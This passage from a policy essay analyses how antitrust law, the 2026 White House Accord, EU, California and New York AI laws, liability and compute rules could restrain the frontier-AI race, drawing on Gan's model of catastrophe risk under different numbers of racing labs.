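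OpenAI's charter illustrates where the Act might begin to apply. The company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If OpenAI merely stopped competing, it would be acting alone, whereas the Act covers agreements. But assisting a rival requires the rival's consent, which could turn the promise into an agreement to produce less.

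Felstead's concern is less that courts would strike down such agreements than that uncertainty deters companies from making them. He describes four ways to reduce it:

| Route | What it would do | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| **Amend the law on joint research** | Allow restrictions on output that demonstrably reduce risk, for a limited time and subject to review | Congress |
| **Copy the cybersecurity exemption of 2015** | Let labs exchange information about dangers without antitrust liability | Congress |
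| **Issue new guidelines** | Say which safety collaborations enforcers regard as acceptable | Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission |
| **Request a business review** | Obtain the Justice Department's view of one specific plan | The labs |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers joint research, already reduces the antitrust risk of shared testing. Courts judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and damages can be limited to the actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so a joint pause would need the amendment.

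Labs can already request a business review, though Felstead calls the procedure onerous. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal, so the agency may be open to writing new guidelines.

An antitrust exemption could also protect an ordinary cartel. Gan would separate agreements on safety standards and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. A cap on research leaves more computing power for customers at first, but makes them wait longer for better models. Gan's model has no prices, so it cannot show whether customers would gain overall. If a law imposed the cap, the labs would not need an agreement, and the antitrust problem would largely disappear.

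### What the White House Accord leaves out

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agrees to four layers of oversight: internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks that the controls work, an independent outsider who audits or evaluates them, and an independent board committee that oversees the results.

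The companies also agree to meet regularly to set safety standards, which may raise antitrust concerns. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though its text says it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. It does not require the companies to publish the audit results, and it sets no limit on how fast they develop AI.

Gan argues that the accord therefore won't slow the race. In the model, a lab that passes every audit still gains as much as before from arriving first, so it still uses half its computing power for capability research. Audits could lead labs to do more safety research, but that alone would have a limited effect. Even if every lab used 25% of its computing power for safety, the probability of catastrophe in the model would be 54% if the labs kept racing, compared with 4% under a common rule on capability research. Making the four layers compulsory would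 not close that gap, because each lab would still choose its own speed.

This is a sound criticism of the accord as a way to slow research, but it has little bearing on minimum safety standards, because the model fixes each lab's safeguards in advance and leaves out how well auditors do their work. An auditor who can see that a company has shortened its tests for weapons risks before a launch might keep standards from falling even while research continues at full speed. Much would depend on who sees the auditor's report, because if only the company does, its rivals get no reassurance and the public cannot object.

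### If every finding were public

Gan finds one remedy that removes the race without directly limiting research. Every lab would publish all its capability findings at once. The labs would then advance together, and no lab would gain a head start from its own discoveries.

A shared frontier removes both the reward for speed and the hazard externality. A lab whose extra research brings its own arrival forward by a month does the same for every other lab. This adds a full month's hazard to the whole industry without changing the lab's chance of winning. The lab gains only an earlier payoff, so it accepts as much delay as it would under a common rule, and the average share of computing power used for capability research falls to the same 0.06%. Removing only the reward for speed would achieve less, because labs with separate frontiers would still ignore most of the hazard they create.

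In practice, publication falls short of this ideal. A lab that delays publication keeps its head start until it publishes, and a lab can also hold back its best work. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read what American labs publish. Releasing a model's weights is not enough either, because people can run the model without learning how the lab built it.

The proposal has another drawback that the model cannot show. Gan interprets the danger as misalignment. If the danger is instead that somebody uses AI to make a weapon, publishing every advance gives more people the means to do harm. In Gan's model, complete publication would slow progress, but a lab that published alone would help its rivals and get nothing back. No government requires such publication, and no frontier lab practises it.

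### What the law already requires

Laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to disclose what they do. Some provisions go further and require a minimum standard of conduct:

| | Main duties to disclose | Duties that set a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Document the model and report serious incidents | Test the model, reduce its systemic risks and protect it against theft |
| **California's SB 53** | Publish a safety framework, a report on each new frontier model and reasons for changing the framework | Follow the published framework |
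| **New York's RAISE Act** | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Follow the published framework |

The European duties apply to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. They come closest to a minimum standard for the industry, because a company cannot satisfy them just by describing weak safeguards honestly. But the Act does not define how much risk is acceptable. Under the accompanying code of practice, signatories promise to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, using criteria they define themselves. Meta declined to sign the code, though it must still comply with the Act.

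California's law requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, even though they make the promises in them voluntarily. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking this law with GPT-5.3-Codex. But if a rival's progress makes a promise inconvenient, the law allows a developer to weaken it, as long as the developer publishes its reasons within 30 days.

New York nearly set a minimum safety standard. A bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators then agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

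How much these rules change a lab's incentives depends on the penalties. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Europe can fine a model's developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous year, or €15 million if that is higher. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, according to figures that Zvi quotes, so the largest European fine it could face in 2026 is about $140 million. By comparison, the earlier upper bound for the cost of a six-week delay was about $4 billion in a single quarter.

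A company that looked only at these sums might prefer the fine. The European Commission has a stronger sanction, which is to order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A company that lost access to the European market would earn nothing there for as long as the order lasted, so the threat grows with its European sales.

### Proposals for binding rules

Amodei's second essay, published in November 2026, proposes mandatory testing and a waiting period. Testing sets a minimum safety standard only if companies cannot release models that fail. If the law only requires a company to test a model and report the result, the company can still release a model that fails, though doing so may be embarrassing.

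A waiting period is easier to enforce than a judgement about risk, because an inspector can check dates. If every lab had to wait, none would fall behind the others by doing so, which removes the main commercial objection to Anthropic's own 14-day rule. But a short wait does little to reduce the reasons to hurry before and after it. In Gan's model, a two-week delay at every lab would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 74%. A wait achieves more if people use it to find faults and the law lets them extend it.

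Liability can make each lab account for the hazard it imposes on others. In Gan's model, labs that count this hazard in full still race for the prize, but the probability of catastrophe falls to 33%. Ordinary negligence law already applies to AI companies, but a company cannot pay more than it has. After its share sale, Anthropic had roughly $210 billion in cash and short-term investments. A disaster that did $2 trillion of damage would cost nearly ten times that amount, and if a disaster destroyed the courts, victims would receive nothing. Compulsory insurance could help with accidents that insurers can price, but it would help less with catastrophes that no insurer could afford to cover.

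A government could also require labs to devote a fixed share of their computing power to safety. No frontier developer faces such a rule today. The rule would stop competition from reducing that share, and a very large share would also slow capability research by leaving less computing power for it. But if the required share is 25%, labs in Gan's model take more computing power from customers and race harder. The rule would also give labs a reason to relabel ordinary product work as safety research. Dean and Larsen's proposed audits are meant to prevent this, and a cap on capability research would need them just as much.

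### Newcomers and foreign rivals

Safety rules that large companies can easily afford to follow may keep small ones out of the market. A compliance programme costing $50 million a year would take a tenth of the revenue of a lab earning $500 million, but less than a thousandth of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. California partly avoids this problem by applying its main requirements only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This exemption is also risky, because a lab with modest sales can still train a frontier model.

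Keeping newcomers out might even reduce the risk of catastrophe. Gan calculates how hard labs race when there are more or fewer of them:

| Number of racing labs | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Two** | 11% | 53% |
| **Three** | 50% | 75% |
| **Four or five** | 95% | 81% |

With more labs, each takes into account a smaller share of the hazard it creates and has more rivals it could beat to the prize. That does not make a duopoly desirable, because the model ignores that two companies could charge customers more and would share control over a very powerful technology. If a rule limited every lab's speed directly, the number of labs would matter much less for safety, so a government would not have to choose between competition and caution.

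Foreign rivals are a more serious difficulty. The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, but neither the EU nor an American state can control how a Chinese lab trains a model for use in China. If American labs slow down, they could lose the lead to a Chinese competitor outside the rules.

The value of a rule that binds only some labs depends on how danger accumulates. Suppose a rule binds three of four equally capable labs. By Gan's formulas, the probability of catastrophe would be about 37% even if the fourth lab raced as fast as the model allows, compared with 81% if all four raced and 6% if the rule bound them all. The rule would remove most of the danger because each lab adds its own share. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on how far the most advanced firm has gone, so the fourth lab would determine the risk and a rule on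 the other three would achieve almost nothing. Gan's model better fits accidents inside individual labs, while Fudenberg and Koh's better fits a danger that arises as soon as anyone builds a system that nobody can control.
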